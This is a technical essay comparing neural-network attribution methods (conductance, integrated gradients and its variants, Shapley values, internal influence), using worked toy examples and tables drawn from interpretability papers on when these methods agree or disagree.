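Dhamdhere and colleagues state that the conductances of the units in any single hidden layer add up to the change in the class score, F(x) − F(x′), and Sarpong and Commey repeat the claim. This holds for a plain feed-forward network but fails if connections bypass the layer. Suppose the class score is 3x + h, where h = max(0, x) is the only unit in its layer, and x goes from 0 to 1. The score rises by 4, but the conductance of h is 1, because the 3x term bypasses the layer.

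The conductances of a set of units add up to the change in the class score if every route from the inputs to the score passes through exactly one of the units. The sum omits the contribution of any route that avoids all of the units, and it counts a route's contribution twice if the route passes through two of them, as happens when the set covers two consecutive layers.

Modern networks commonly have connections that bypass layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, each block adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, so information can skip any block. The conductances of a block's neurons therefore account only for what flows through that block.

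*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) accounts for residual connections that bypass a component by rewriting the transformer as a sequence of layers, each containing both the residual stream and the current component's activations. Every path then passes through every layer. Computing conductance on these layers therefore includes the bypass's share and restores the correct total.

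### Two units that multiply

Conductance starts to differ from other measures of importance when units interact. Let x go from 0 to 1 in this network:

h₁ = x

h₂ = max(0, 2x − 1)

class score F = h₁ × h₂

Both activations and the class score go from 0 to 1. Llama and many other language models contain layers that multiply activations in this way. Six methods give four different answers:

| Method | h₁ | h₂ | Sum |
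|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Straight line in activation space | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Shapley values, with units as players | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| IG-inputs | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| IG-activations, one unit at a time | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ablating one unit | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The derivative of a product with respect to one factor is the other factor. Until x reaches 0.5, h₂ is zero, so the rise in h₁ has no effect on the score. In the second half of the line, h₁ rises by 0.5 while h₂ averages 0.5, which gives h₁ a conductance of 0.25. The conductance of h₂ is larger, at 0.75, because its entire rise of 1 happens in that half, when h₁ averages 0.75.

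Shrikumar and colleagues' sum gives (0.3, 0.8) with ten steps and (0.255, 0.755) with 100 steps. The totals, 1.1 and 1.01, exceed the actual change of 1 because of numerical error. Averaging the gradients at the two ends of each step would give the exact answer with only two steps.

A straight line in activation space raises h₁ and h₂ together from 0 to 1, so each unit gets an attribution of 0.5. Captum's LayerIntegratedGradients uses this path, whereas LayerConductance uses the curve that the activations trace as the input changes. The straight line passes through (0.5, 0.5), which the network never produces, because h₂ is 0 when h₁ is 0.5. Shapley values also give each unit 0.5, since neither can raise the score without the other.

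### IG-inputs and IG-activations

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare conductance with two methods that language-model researchers now use more often. They call conductance "arguably the most principled" way to apply integrated gradients inside a network, but note that recent benchmarks of gradient-based attribution don't include it.

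Their name for one of the alternatives is IG-inputs. It comes from Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, who used it to score the connections between components of the language model GPT-2 small. Their baseline is an altered sentence, such as "The key on the cabinet" in place of "The keys on the cabinet". For a hidden unit, the formula is

IG-inputs(h) ≈ [h(x) − h(x′)] × (1/n) × Σₖ ∂F/∂h(x⁽ᵏ⁾)

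The gradients come from the same points as in conductance. The difference is that IG-inputs averages them first and then multiplies by the total change in activation, whereas conductance multiplies each gradient by the change in its own step. The exact gap between the two is

Cond(h) − IG-inputs(h) = covariance of ∂F/∂h and dh/dt along the line

If a unit changes at a constant rate, the covariance is zero and the methods agree. h₁ does, and both methods give it 0.25. But h₂ changes only in the second half of the line, where its gradient averages 0.75. IG-inputs uses the average over the whole line, which is 0.5, so its attributions leave out a quarter of the class score.

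Arora and colleagues describe the path integral in IG-inputs as misspecified. That is fair if the aim is to divide up the class score, but Hanna and colleagues wanted to rank connections and keep the most important ones, and their main concern was zero gradients. They sometimes used KL divergence to measure how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones. On the original sentence, both the divergence and its gradient are exactly zero, so multiplying the gradient by the change would score every connection as zero. Averaging the gradient over points between the two sentences avoids this, and five steps were enough for their purposes.

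In their appendix, Arora and colleagues omit the factor 1/n from the formulas for both alternatives, although they include it in the main text's formula for IG-activations. With ten steps, this makes every score ten times too large but doesn't change the ranking. Their integral for conductance is also wrong, because it moves the unit's activation in a straight line from its baseline value to its actual value while taking the gradients at the interpolated inputs, which would turn conductance into IG-inputs. The sum below the integral is correct.

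IG-activations comes from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). It keeps the input fixed and moves the unit itself from its baseline activation to its actual one:

IG-activations(h) ≈ [h(x) − h(x′)] × (1/n) × Σₖ ∂F/∂h, with h set to h(x′) + (k/n)[h(x) − h(x′)]

In Arora and colleagues' version of the method, only one unit changes and the rest of the layer keeps its actual activations. In the example, h₂ stays at 1 while h₁ goes from 0 to 1, so the class score equals h₁ and h₁'s attribution is 1. By the same calculation, h₂'s attribution is also 1. Each unit gets credit for the whole product, so the attributions sum to twice the change in the score.

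Ablating a single unit gives the same answer, because when only one variable changes, the integral of the derivative equals the change in the function, which is what ablation measures. *Sparse Feature Circuits* presents the method as a way to approximate the effect of ablation. But using it for one unit at a time would be inefficient, because it replaces a single forward pass with n forward and backward passes.

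The method saves computation only if many units move together. Hanna and colleagues describe the original procedure as using n passes per group of features that the network computes in parallel, rather than n per feature. This suggests that the whole group moves at once. If so, the calculation follows a straight line in activation space and gives (0.5, 0.5) in the example instead of (1, 1). Anyone who compares published IG-activations scores with ablation should check which version the code computes.

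### The case for a straight line in activation space

*Interpretability*, a post by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research about attribution between hidden layers, gives the best-developed argument for replacing the curved path with a straight one. A layer's activations form a vector that can be written in many coordinate systems. The researchers argue that any structure that matters to the computation should not depend on the choice of coordinates, so they add an axiom called *consistency under coordinate transformations*. If we rotate the axes so that the activation vector lies along one of them, that axis should get all the credit, since the activations along the others are zero.

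The two activations in the example show what this requires. Let p be the coordinate along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and q the coordinate at right angles to it. The actual activations have q = 0. On the straight line q stays at 0, so it gets no credit whatever the class score is. On the path that conductance follows, q moves away from 0 and comes back. With h₂² as the class score, conductance gives 0.75 to p and 0.25 to q, which violates the axiom. (With the product h₁h₂, the gains and losses of q cancel, so conductance happens to pass.)

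To prove that only the straight line satisfies the axiom, Apollo Research uses a function that grows along the activation vector but shrinks towards zero with distance from it. A path that leaves the line loses some output on the way out and regains more on the way back, because by then it has moved further along the vector. The sideways direction therefore receives positive credit.

The proof has a gap because it relies on the claim about monotone paths that Lundstrom and colleagues refuted for neural networks. It also needs their axiom of non-decreasing positivity.

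Even with the gap closed, the result doesn't rule out conductance. The axioms apply to methods that use only a layer's activations and the function above it, whereas conductance also depends on the layers below. If h₂ were x instead of max(0, 2x − 1), both activations would still go from 0 to 1 and the class score would still be their product, but the conductances would be (0.5, 0.5). The straight line is better for questions about the upper part of the network alone. Conductance suits questions about how the inputs' effect travels through the whole network, and its path contains only activations that the network produces for some input.

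The argument for coordinate consistency is also weaker for hidden units than for the outputs of an MLP layer or the residual stream. Apollo Research argues that hidden layers have no obviously special set of axes. Arora and colleagues point out that the activations inside an MLP layer, a block of ordinary hidden units, do have one, because the nonlinearity acts on each unit separately. Rotating the axes before a ReLU would change what the network computes. The block's outputs have no such axes, because the next set of weights has mixed the units together.

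A straight line also needs a baseline activation, and Apollo Research has no principled way to choose one. Zero is simple, but a layer with biases may not map zero to zero. The average activation over a data set has a similar problem, because the average of one layer usually doesn't produce the average of the next. The shares in one layer then fail to add up to the activations in the layer above. Bushnaq and colleagues, who use the straight line between neighbouring layers, avoid this by rewriting the network so that every layer maps zero to zero. Conductance runs the network on a baseline input, which gives consistent baseline activations in every layer without rewriting.

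### Internal influence and the objection to completeness

Both the straight line and conductance satisfy completeness, but some researchers see no need for it. A commenter on Apollo Research's post doubted that any sensible method could have the property and saw no reason to care about the derivative at the baseline. Someone replied that completeness keeps attributions properly normalised, and that numbers without some such bound hardly count as attributions, but was not very confident of this and invited counterarguments.

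Leino and colleagues had raised a similar objection in 2018 in defence of their own measure, *internal influence*, which averages ∂F/∂h over a set of inputs the researcher chooses. If the set is a single image, internal influence is the ordinary gradient. Leino and colleagues averaged over all images of a class to build single-class detectors. Averaging over points on the line from baseline to input gives the version that Dhamdhere and colleagues tested, which is named InternalInfluence in Captum. Multiplying this version by the unit's total change in activation gives IG-inputs.

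Leino and colleagues derive the measure from axioms that don't include completeness. For network inputs there are three:

- In a linear model, the influence of an input is its coefficient.
- Two functions with the same derivatives on the chosen inputs have the same influences.
- The influence over a mixture of data sets is the weighted average of the separate influences.

At any single point, a function has the same derivative as some linear model, so its influence there must be that derivative. A data set is a mixture of points, so the function's influence over the data set must be the average derivative. Two further axioms extend the result from inputs to hidden units. Dhamdhere and colleagues don't offer a uniqueness theorem like this for conductance, but defend it as a natural way to split integrated gradients.

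Dhamdhere and colleagues criticise internal influence using the example of a unit h = −x and a class score equal to h. As x goes from 0 to 1, the score falls from 0 to −1. The conductance of h is −1, but its internal influence is 1, which they regard as the wrong sign. Leino and colleagues reply that this criticism assumes completeness, whereas influence measures how sensitive the score is to a unit, not how much of the score the unit accounts for. They add that completeness isn't universal even in game theory. One index of voting power satisfies it and another doesn't, and which is appropriate depends on how independently the players act.

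Both signs are right in this example, since raising h would raise the score, but the actual change in h lowered it. The criticism applies only to someone who reads influence as a share of the score. That reading also fails because influence depends on a unit's scale. If we double the activation of h₁ in the two-unit network and halve the weight that follows it, the score stays the same and the conductance of h₁ stays at 0.25, but its internal influence falls from 0.25 to 0.125.

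Whether completeness is necessary therefore depends on the question being asked. In the two-unit network, ablation gives each unit a value of 1, which is the correct effect of removing that unit alone. These values can't be shares, because they add up to 2 and the total to be divided is 1.

### The 2018 experiments

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an Inception image classifier with 5,484 filters. For each of 100 ImageNet images, they took the ten filters with the highest conductance and switched each one off in turn, then compared the drop in the top class's logit with the filter's conductance. They repeated the process for three other measures. They also ran a similar test on the 256 filters of the sentiment model, with 100 sentences. The correlations with ablation were:

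| Measure | Image classifier | Sentiment model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Gradient times activation did best, but Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that the test favours it. Both ablating a filter and taking the gradient at the actual input leave the other filters at their actual activations. In the two-unit network, gradient times activation and ablation both give (1, 1), while conductance gives (0.25, 0.75). Dhamdhere and colleagues therefore use the test only to separate conductance and gradient times activation from the other two measures. By the same reasoning, the correlation of 0.79 doesn't show that conductance divides the score correctly, since a method could do that and still disagree with ablation.

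They attribute the negative correlation for internal influence to the factors that this measure leaves out. One of these, the word's embedding, was mostly negative in this model. Shrikumar and colleagues' formula combines the missing factors into one, dh/dt, so influence can have the opposite sign to conductance when a unit's activation falls along the path from the baseline to the input.

The effect of removing several filters together depends less on the gradient at the actual input. When Dhamdhere and colleagues removed filters in order of conductance, the image classifier changed its prediction after 3.7 filters on average, and only three of the 100 images needed more than ten. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for only five images. They don't report the same test for gradient times activation, so the results can't show which of the two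 leading measures is better.

Their feature-selection experiment does compare all four. They chose four sets of five ImageNet classes, such as five breeds of dog or five types of boat, with about 30 training images and 20 test images per class. Each measure selected the filters that mattered most to any of the five classes, and a simple linear classifier then had to tell the classes apart from those filters alone. The accuracies over all four sets were:

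| Measure | 5 filters | 10 filters | 15 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 68.9% | 81.6% | 86.0% | 87.8% |
| Gradient times activation | 56.9% | 76.0% | 79.7% | 84.4% |
| Internal influence | 48.5% | 62.2% | 71.4% | 72.5% |
| Activation | 46.5% | 48.5% | 55.8% | 60.5% |

Conductance led throughout, by 12 percentage points with five filters and by 3.4 with 20. The smaller lead amounts to only about a dozen test images, and on the boats internal influence was slightly ahead with 15 filters. The experiment measures how useful filters are for telling classes apart in a new classifier, which differs from their credit for a class score. A filter can be useful in the new classifier even if the original network makes little use of it.

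Shrikumar and colleagues changed the ablation test to match the baseline. Using a small network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST data set, they took the 10% of units in a layer whose activations differed most from those on a black image. They set all of these units to their black-image activations at once and compared the change in the output with the sum of the units' attributions. The output was the top logit minus the average over all classes. The table gives the mean absolute error for each convolutional layer and the running time:

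| Method | Error, layer 1 | Error, layer 2 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total conductance, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 | 564 |
| Total conductance, 100 steps | 458.5 | 255.7 | 1,083 |
| Gradient times change in activation | 457.3 | 255.3 | 14 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule only | 454.4 | 255.1 | 14 |
| DeepLIFT, default settings | 422.2 | 145.7 | 15 |

Taking ten times as many steps didn't reduce the error of conductance, so the error comes from what conductance measures and not from the approximation of the integral. DeepLIFT with only the Rescale rule, the version described earlier, was again close to integrated gradients. DeepLIFT's default settings add the RevealCancel rule in the fully connected layers. This rule is meant for cases where both Rescale and integrated gradients fail, and it made a large difference in the second layer.

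Shrikumar and colleagues still hesitate to recommend DeepLIFT in every case, because it lacks implementation invariance. They also warn against giving much weight to the good result for gradient times change in activation, because the method can fail badly when a network saturates. Conductance can run faster than their timings suggest, since their code processed the steps for one image at a time and larger batches would have been faster.

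## When the methods must agree and when they can differ

Integrated gradients (IG) and Shapley values give the same attributions for the class score 10v − 2u, but different ones for the three-input unit max(0, x₁ − 1.2x₂ + x₃), because its inputs interact. On some functions the definitions force the methods to agree, so comparing them there tests only the software. The results for these functions assume exact Shapley values and one fixed baseline x′ for every method, because sampling error or different baselines can make the attributions differ.

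### Linear functions

If F = a₀ + a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ, gradient times input, IG and Shapley values all give input i the share

aᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

The derivative with respect to input i is aᵢ everywhere, so its value at the input equals its average along the line. Switching input i from its baseline value to its actual value changes F by the same amount whichever other inputs are already on, so averaging over orders gives that amount too.

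Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, used this result as a sanity check. They trained a linear classifier to classify film reviews by sentiment from 32,768 features of GPT-2 Small's internal activations, and the three methods gave identical attributions. Since this left no differences to compare, they also trained a classifier with 32 ReLU hidden units, for which the attributions differed.

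A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and the methods depend on its behavior in different regions. Gradient times input matches IG if the gradient is constant along the line from baseline to input. Shapley values also depend on the network's output at the other corners of the box between those two points. The three-input unit is linear along the line, so gradient times input and IG agree. But its weighted sum is negative at three of the box's eight corners, so the Shapley values differ.

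Moving the baseline closer to the input can remove this disagreement. With the baseline (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), the weighted sum is positive at all eight corners, and every method gives (0.1, −0.12, 0.1). But these attributions account for a change of only 0.08 in an activation of 0.8.

### Sums of one-input functions

Suppose that F is a sum of functions of single inputs, f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ). Each function can bend as much as it likes. IG and Shapley values still agree, and both give input i the share

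fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(x′ᵢ)

When F is a sum of functions fᵢ(xᵢ), each of a single input, IG and Shapley values both give input i the change in fᵢ from its baseline value. For IG, the derivative with respect to xᵢ depends only on xᵢ, so integrating it gives that change. For Shapley values, switching on input i changes F by the same amount whatever the order of the inputs. Gradient times input can differ from both. For x² at x = 2 with a zero baseline, it gives 8, while the other two give 4.

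IG and Shapley values can differ only if inputs interact. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proves that, for a given baseline, every function splits in exactly one way into a constant, functions of one input, and pure interactions. A pure interaction depends on two or more inputs and is zero whenever any of them is at its baseline. With a zero baseline, x₁ + x₁x₂² splits into a function of one input, x₁, and a pure interaction, x₁x₂². Because both methods satisfy linearity, any difference between them comes from how they divide the pure interactions.

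Measuring the interaction only at the input can't rule out a difference between Shapley values and IG. The function x₁²x₂ − x₁x₂² is 0 at all four corners of the square between (0, 0) and (1, 1), so both Shapley values are 0. The function is mostly nonzero inside the square, and IG gives (1/3, −1/3).

### The order of the inputs to one unit

IG and Shapley values can't rank two inputs in opposite orders if the hidden unit has the form h = g(w·x + b) and g never decreases. This holds even though the nonlinearity acts on the weighted sum of the inputs, which usually makes them interact. Let cᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) be the contribution of input i to the change in the weighted sum, and suppose c₁ > c₂.

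Integrated gradients multiplies every contribution by the same factor, the change in activation divided by the change in the weighted sum. This factor can't be negative if the activation function g never decreases, so x₁'s attribution is at least as large as x₂'s.

For Shapley values, we can pair each order of joining with the order that swaps x₁ and x₂. Over each pair, x₁'s credit minus x₂'s credit is a sum of terms of the form v(S ∪ {x₁}) − v(S ∪ {x₂}), where S contains neither input. None of these terms is negative, because the weighted sum is higher with x₁ than with x₂. So x₁ again gets at least as much credit as x₂.

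The signs can't conflict either. Both methods give zero to an input with zero weight, and comparing any other input with this one shows that its share never has the opposite sign to its contribution.

One method can still separate inputs that the other ties:

| Unit, at (1, 1) with a zero baseline | IG | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| max(0, x₁ − 1.1x₂) | (0, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| min(1, 2x₁ + x₂) | (0.667, 0.333) | (0.5, 0.5) |

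The first row is another case of a unit that stays off along the whole line. In the second row, either input alone saturates the unit, so the two inputs get equal Shapley values even though x₁ has twice the weight.

The order by magnitude can also change, which matters because many rankings ignore the sign. On the three-input unit, IG ranks x₂ first, with a magnitude of 1.2 against 1 for each of the other two inputs. Shapley values rank it last, with 0.733 against 0.767. Such a reversal can happen only between an input that raises the weighted sum and one that lowers it, because when two inputs both raise or both lower the sum, their order by magnitude follows from their signed order.

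ReLU, sigmoid and tanh units all meet the condition on g. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU used in many language models, does not, because it dips slightly below zero for negative sums and then rises back towards zero as the sums become more negative. Suppose two inputs contribute −1 and −3 to a GELU unit's weighted sum, which starts from 0. IG gives about −0.00003 and −0.0001, so the first input ranks higher. The Shapley values are about −0.08 and 0.08, so the second input ranks higher and its value is positive instead of negative.

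### Products of powers

The order can also reverse when the output isn't a function of a single weighted sum. Products of powers show why, because the two methods divide a product's value among its inputs by simple rules. In a product of n inputs with a zero baseline, input i has exponent mᵢ and the exponents add up to M.

At the point tx on the line, xᵢ times the derivative with respect to that input is mᵢ × t^(M−1) × F(x). The integral of t^(M−1) from 0 to 1 is 1/M, so

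IGᵢ = (mᵢ/M) × F(x)

For Shapley values, the product is an all-or-nothing payoff, because it stays at zero until every input is on, so each input gets F(x)/n.

Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, work through x₁ + x₁x₂². With I standing for the interaction x₁x₂², the shares are:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum | Shares at (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
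| Gradient times input | x₁ + I | 2I | x₁ + 3I | (5, 8) |
| IG | x₁ + I/3 | 2I/3 | x₁ + I | (2.33, 2.67) |
| Shapley values | x₁ + I/2 | I/2 | x₁ + I | (3, 2) |

At (1, 2), where the output is 5, IG ranks x₂ first while Shapley values rank x₁ first. To find the source of such differences, Baniecki and colleagues also measure how much of one input's share depends on the others. They keep that input on and treat its share as the payoff of a new game among the remaining inputs. In this example, all three methods give x₁ the same credit on its own and give x₂ none, so they differ only in I.

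Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prefer to divide credit in proportion to the exponents, as IG does. They consider x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with both inputs equal to 2, where IG gives x₁ 100/101 of the credit and Shapley values give it half. They call the equal split intuitively incorrect, given what we know about the function. But removing either input reduces the output to zero, which is a reason to credit the two equally.

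The exponents also depend on how the model encodes its inputs. If a model receives y = x₂² instead of x₂, it can produce the same outputs with x₁ + x₁y, and IG then splits the interaction equally. The Shapley values don't change, because they use only the outputs at the corners. IG therefore suits someone who cares how the output grows between the baseline and the input, if the scale of each input is meaningful. If the scale is arbitrary, the Shapley values' equal split is easier to defend.

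The smaller steps that turn Shapley values into IG also connect these two rules. With m steps per input, x₁ gets (2m + 1)/(6m) of the interaction x₁x₂². This share is 1/2 with one step, 0.417 with two and 0.35 with ten, and it approaches IG's 1/3 as m grows. *GRALIS* (2026) credits Belahcen and Mussard with a method that uses grids of such steps to divide interactions unequally.

The two rules coincide when all the exponents are 1, so IG and Shapley values agree on x₁x₂ and on any other polynomial that is linear in each input separately. They also agree on every quadratic function, since each of its terms contains either one input or a product of two. Inputs must therefore interact for the methods to differ, but not every interaction makes them differ. For polynomials, they can differ only when there is a term of third order or higher, such as x₁x₂².

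Sundararajan and Najmi give an example with such terms, (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1). It expands into x₁³ + 3x₁²x₂ + 3x₁x₂² + x₂³, or 125 + 75 + 15 + 1. IG gives x₁ all of the 125, two thirds of the 75 and one third of the 15, for a total of 180, which leaves 36 for x₂. Shapley values split both middle terms equally, which gives 170 to x₁ and 46 to x₂.

The rules apply to differences from the baseline rather than to the raw inputs. For x₁x₂² at (1, 2) with baseline (0, 1), let d = x₂ − 1. The function becomes x₁ + 2x₁d + x₁d², so IG gives (2.33, 1.67). Applying the rules to the original exponents would incorrectly give (1.33, 2.67).

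Lundstrom and Razaviyayn extend the exponent rule to analytic functions through their Taylor series. This requires the series about the baseline to converge all the way to the input. Some analytic functions don't meet this condition. For example, the series for 1/(1 + x²) about 0 diverges once x exceeds 1. Functions with a ReLU kink between the baseline and the input have no such series.

### Attribution through a first-layer unit

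A unit's conductance for each input and the unit's own IG are two lists of shares that can look quite different. For a unit in the first hidden layer, however, they are always proportional. If h = g(w·x + b), its derivative with respect to input i is wᵢg′(z), and its conductance is

Condᵢ(h) = wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h) × g′(z) dt

The integral is the same for every input. The integrated gradients of the unit's activation have the same form without ∂F/∂h, so multiplying them by a single factor gives the attributions through the unit. When the activation changes, this factor is the unit's total conductance divided by that change. For the unit u = max(0, 3a + b), the factor is −8/4 = −2, so the activation's attributions to the inputs, (3, 1), become (−6, −2) through the unit.

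A negative factor reverses the order of the inputs, and a factor of zero makes every share zero, for instance when the class score doesn't depend on the unit. If the factor isn't zero, the correlation between the two lists is 1 or −1. A heat map of conductance for a first-layer unit therefore differs from a heat map of the unit's own IG only in sign and scale.

This result covers convolutional units in the first layer, because they also apply a nonlinearity to a weighted sum of pixels. It doesn't cover the first MLP layer of a typical language model, since attention and normalisation come before it.

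In deeper layers, different inputs can affect the unit at different points along the line. Conductance weights each point by the class score's sensitivity to the unit, so it can favour one input over another. Consider this network, with both inputs going from 0 to 1:

p = max(0, 2x₁ − 1)

q = 1 − max(0, 1 − 2x₂)

h = max(0, p + q)

Over the first half of the line, q rises from 0 to 1 while p stays at 0. Over the second half, p rises from 0 to 1 while q stays at 1. The inputs contribute equally to h, so the IG of h are (1, 1). If the score for class A is max(0, h − 1), only the second half of the line affects it, and the attribution through h is (1, 0). If the score for class B is min(1, h), only the first half affects it, and the attribution is (0, 1). Neither attribution can be obtained by multiplying (1, 1) by a single factor.

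### Importance in the last hidden layer

The two lists become proportional again, at any depth, if the class score's sensitivity to the unit is constant along the line. This happens in the last hidden layer of an ordinary classifier, where each logit is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant:

F = a₀ + a₁h₁ + … + aₘhₘ

Attribution through unit j then equals aⱼ times the unit's own IG. In a plain feed-forward classifier, the two can therefore have different patterns only in the layers between the first and the last.

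The same linearity makes several measures of a unit's importance coincide. Total conductance is the integral of aⱼ over the change in hⱼ, which is

aⱼ × [hⱼ(x) − hⱼ(x′)]

Adding unit j changes the score by this amount no matter which other units are present, so this amount is also the unit's Shapley value. Resetting the unit to its baseline activation removes the same amount, so ablation gives the same value.

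These three measures also agree if the score is a sum of nonlinear functions of single units, by the same argument as for sums of one-input functions. Interactions between units break the agreement. For the product h₁h₂ in the earlier two-unit network, conductance gave (0.25, 0.75), Shapley values gave (0.5, 0.5) and ablation gave (1, 1).

The result applies to the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, because the network only averages those activations over positions before it computes the logits. Many language models normalise their activations just before the logits, so the result doesn't apply to their last MLP layer. The result also requires ablation to set units to their baseline activations rather than to zero.

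### Different baselines

Even methods that must agree on a function can give different results if they use different baselines. For example, the function x² has only one input, so IG and Shapley values must both assign it the whole change in output from the baseline, and they agree whenever they use the same baselines. Suppose x = 2 and the background has two examples, −1 and 1. With the average example, 0, as the baseline, the change is 4. With either example as the baseline, the change is 4 − 1 = 3, so the average over the background is also 3. IG from the average baseline therefore differs by 1 from Shapley values averaged over the background.

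The gap is the average output on the background minus the output on the average example. It is zero for linear functions and can't be negative for convex ones, including a first-layer ReLU unit. For max(0, x) at x = 2 with the same background, using the average example as the baseline gives 2, while averaging over the background gives 1.5.

In Xie and Al-Moubayed's experiment, the SHAP values used 100 background examples, while the formula for IG has a single baseline. This makes no difference for the linear classifier if the baseline is the average example. For the ReLU classifier, the two methods may have divided different totals, so part of their disagreement could come from this difference in set-up. Averaging IG over the same 100 examples would remove the difference in totals.

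The shares also depend on whether we draw the inputs' background values together or separately. Sundararajan and Najmi consider x₁x₂ with a background split equally between (0, 0) and (1, 1). The output at (1, 1) is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the shares at (1, 1) add up to the difference, 0.5. If we draw each input's value separately, (0, 1) and (1, 0) also appear, so the average output falls to 0.25 and the shares add up to 0.75.

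Sundararajan and Najmi prove that conditioning on the inputs that are present gives the same Shapley values as averaging over the background when the inputs are independent. When the inputs are dependent, the values can differ, but Sarpong and Commey's claim that they always do is too strong. For example, both definitions give the same values for a constant function.

### Logits and probabilities

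The choice between a logit and a probability can change both the signs of the shares and whether the methods agree. Suppose that a classifier has two classes, with these logits:

A = 2x₁ + x₂

B = 2x₂

The softmax gives class A a probability of 1/(1 + e^−(A−B)), which depends only on A − B = 2x₁ − x₂. At (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the shares are:

| Output explained | Change to divide | Gradient times input | IG | Shapley values |
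|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit A | 3 | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Logit A minus logit B | 1 | (2, −1) | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| Probability of A | 0.231 | (0.393, −0.197) | (0.462, −0.231) | (0.421, −0.190) |

The share of x₂ is positive for logit A but negative for the probability of class A, because x₂ raises logit B by more than it raises logit A. Both signs are correct because they refer to different outputs. The three methods agree on the logits, which are linear, but not on the probability, because the softmax makes the inputs interact.

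The difference between the logits compares the classes without adding this interaction. With more than two classes, it compares class A with only one other class, so the choice of that class also affects the shares.

The softmax also creates interactions between hidden units. For units in the last hidden layer, conductance, Shapley values and ablation must agree when they are applied to a logit, but they can disagree when they are applied to the corresponding probability. A study that applies one method to logits and another to probabilities would therefore find disagreement even if the logits are linear in the hidden units.

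### Interactions as a source of disagreement

Interactions also cause attribution methods other than IG and Shapley values to disagree. In *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024) analyse SHAP alongside two methods from statistics, partial dependence and permutation importance. Partial dependence measures what an input adds when all the others come from the background, and permutation importance measures what is lost when only that input does. If a single baseline replaces the background, the local version of partial dependence measures the effect of adding the input first, and the local version of permutation importance measures the effect of adding it last.

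Each method gives an input full credit for its one-input part, but they divide interactions differently. For the three-input unit at (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, the results are:

| Method | Credit to each of k interacting inputs | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | none | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 1/k of the interaction | 0.767 | −0.733 | 0.767 |
| Permutation importance | the whole interaction | 0.8 | −1.2 | 0.8 |

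Laberge and colleagues prove that the average squared distance between any two of these local methods is zero if the model has no interactions over a box that contains the background, so if two of them disagree, the model has interactions. The proof doesn't cover IG, but the result for sums of one-input functions gives the same conclusion for IG and Shapley values with a shared baseline.

The methods need a shared definition of absence here, because conditioning can give credit to an input that the model never uses, even if the model has no interactions. In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) name two main sources of disagreement: how methods handle interactions and how they handle dependencies between inputs.

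Laberge and colleagues reduce disagreement by splitting the data into regions where the model has weaker interactions. In one example, the model returns x₀ if x₁ is at least 0 and x₂ otherwise. Over the whole data set, the methods disagreed strongly about the importance of x₁. A decision tree designed to reduce interactions split the data at x₁ = 0.02, close to the true boundary, and the methods then largely agreed within each region.

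They tested such trees on random forests and boosted trees trained on six real data sets. For one model that predicts bicycle rentals, permutation importance ranked "working day" second among the inputs, SHAP ranked it fourth, and partial dependence gave it no importance. All such trees for this data set first split the data into working days and other days.

Smaller regions can reduce disagreement just by making every attribution smaller, as the baseline (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) did for the three-input unit. Even random splits had this effect. Laberge and colleagues therefore also tried ordinary regression trees, which directly reduce the variation in the model's output within each region. These trees produced the smallest attributions, but the trees that targeted interactions reduced disagreement more, so shrinkage alone can't explain the improvement. However, users have to understand a separate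 explanation for each region.

### Grouping inputs

Grouping inputs that interact can also reduce disagreement. In *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, Laberge and Ahmad (2026) consider groups such as patches of pixels and compare methods including IG. They prove that interactions between groups cause the disagreements, both among attribution methods and among the metrics for scoring them. Without such interactions, a single explanation is optimal on all these metrics.

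IG and Shapley values agree on group totals when the output is a sum of functions of separate groups. Switching on a group then always changes the output by the change in that group's function. This change is the group's Shapley value, and by completeness it is also the sum of its members' IG. Interactions inside the group don't affect this agreement, because the total doesn't depend on how they are divided among the members.

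The choice of groups matters, as x₁x₂² + 3x₃ at (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline shows:

| Players | IG | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| x₁; x₂; x₃ | 0.333; 0.667; 3 | 0.5; 0.5; 3 |
| x₁ and x₂ together; x₃ | 1; 3 | 1; 3 |
| x₁; x₂ and x₃ together | 0.333; 3.667 | 0.5; 3.5 |

Grouping x₁ with x₂ removes the disagreement because these are the inputs that interact. The methods still differ if x₂ is grouped with x₃ instead, because the interaction is then between groups.

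Laberge and Ahmad report that their grouping method reduces disagreement on tables and images. But when many inputs interact, complete agreement may require very large groups. In the three-input unit, grouping x₁ and x₂ reduces the largest gap between IG and Shapley values from 0.467 to 0.1. Only putting all three inputs in one group removes the gap, and that explanation gives only the total change in activation, 0.8. Large groups also make a share harder to interpret, and Laberge and Ahmad ask in their conference slides how to interpret a group's contribution.

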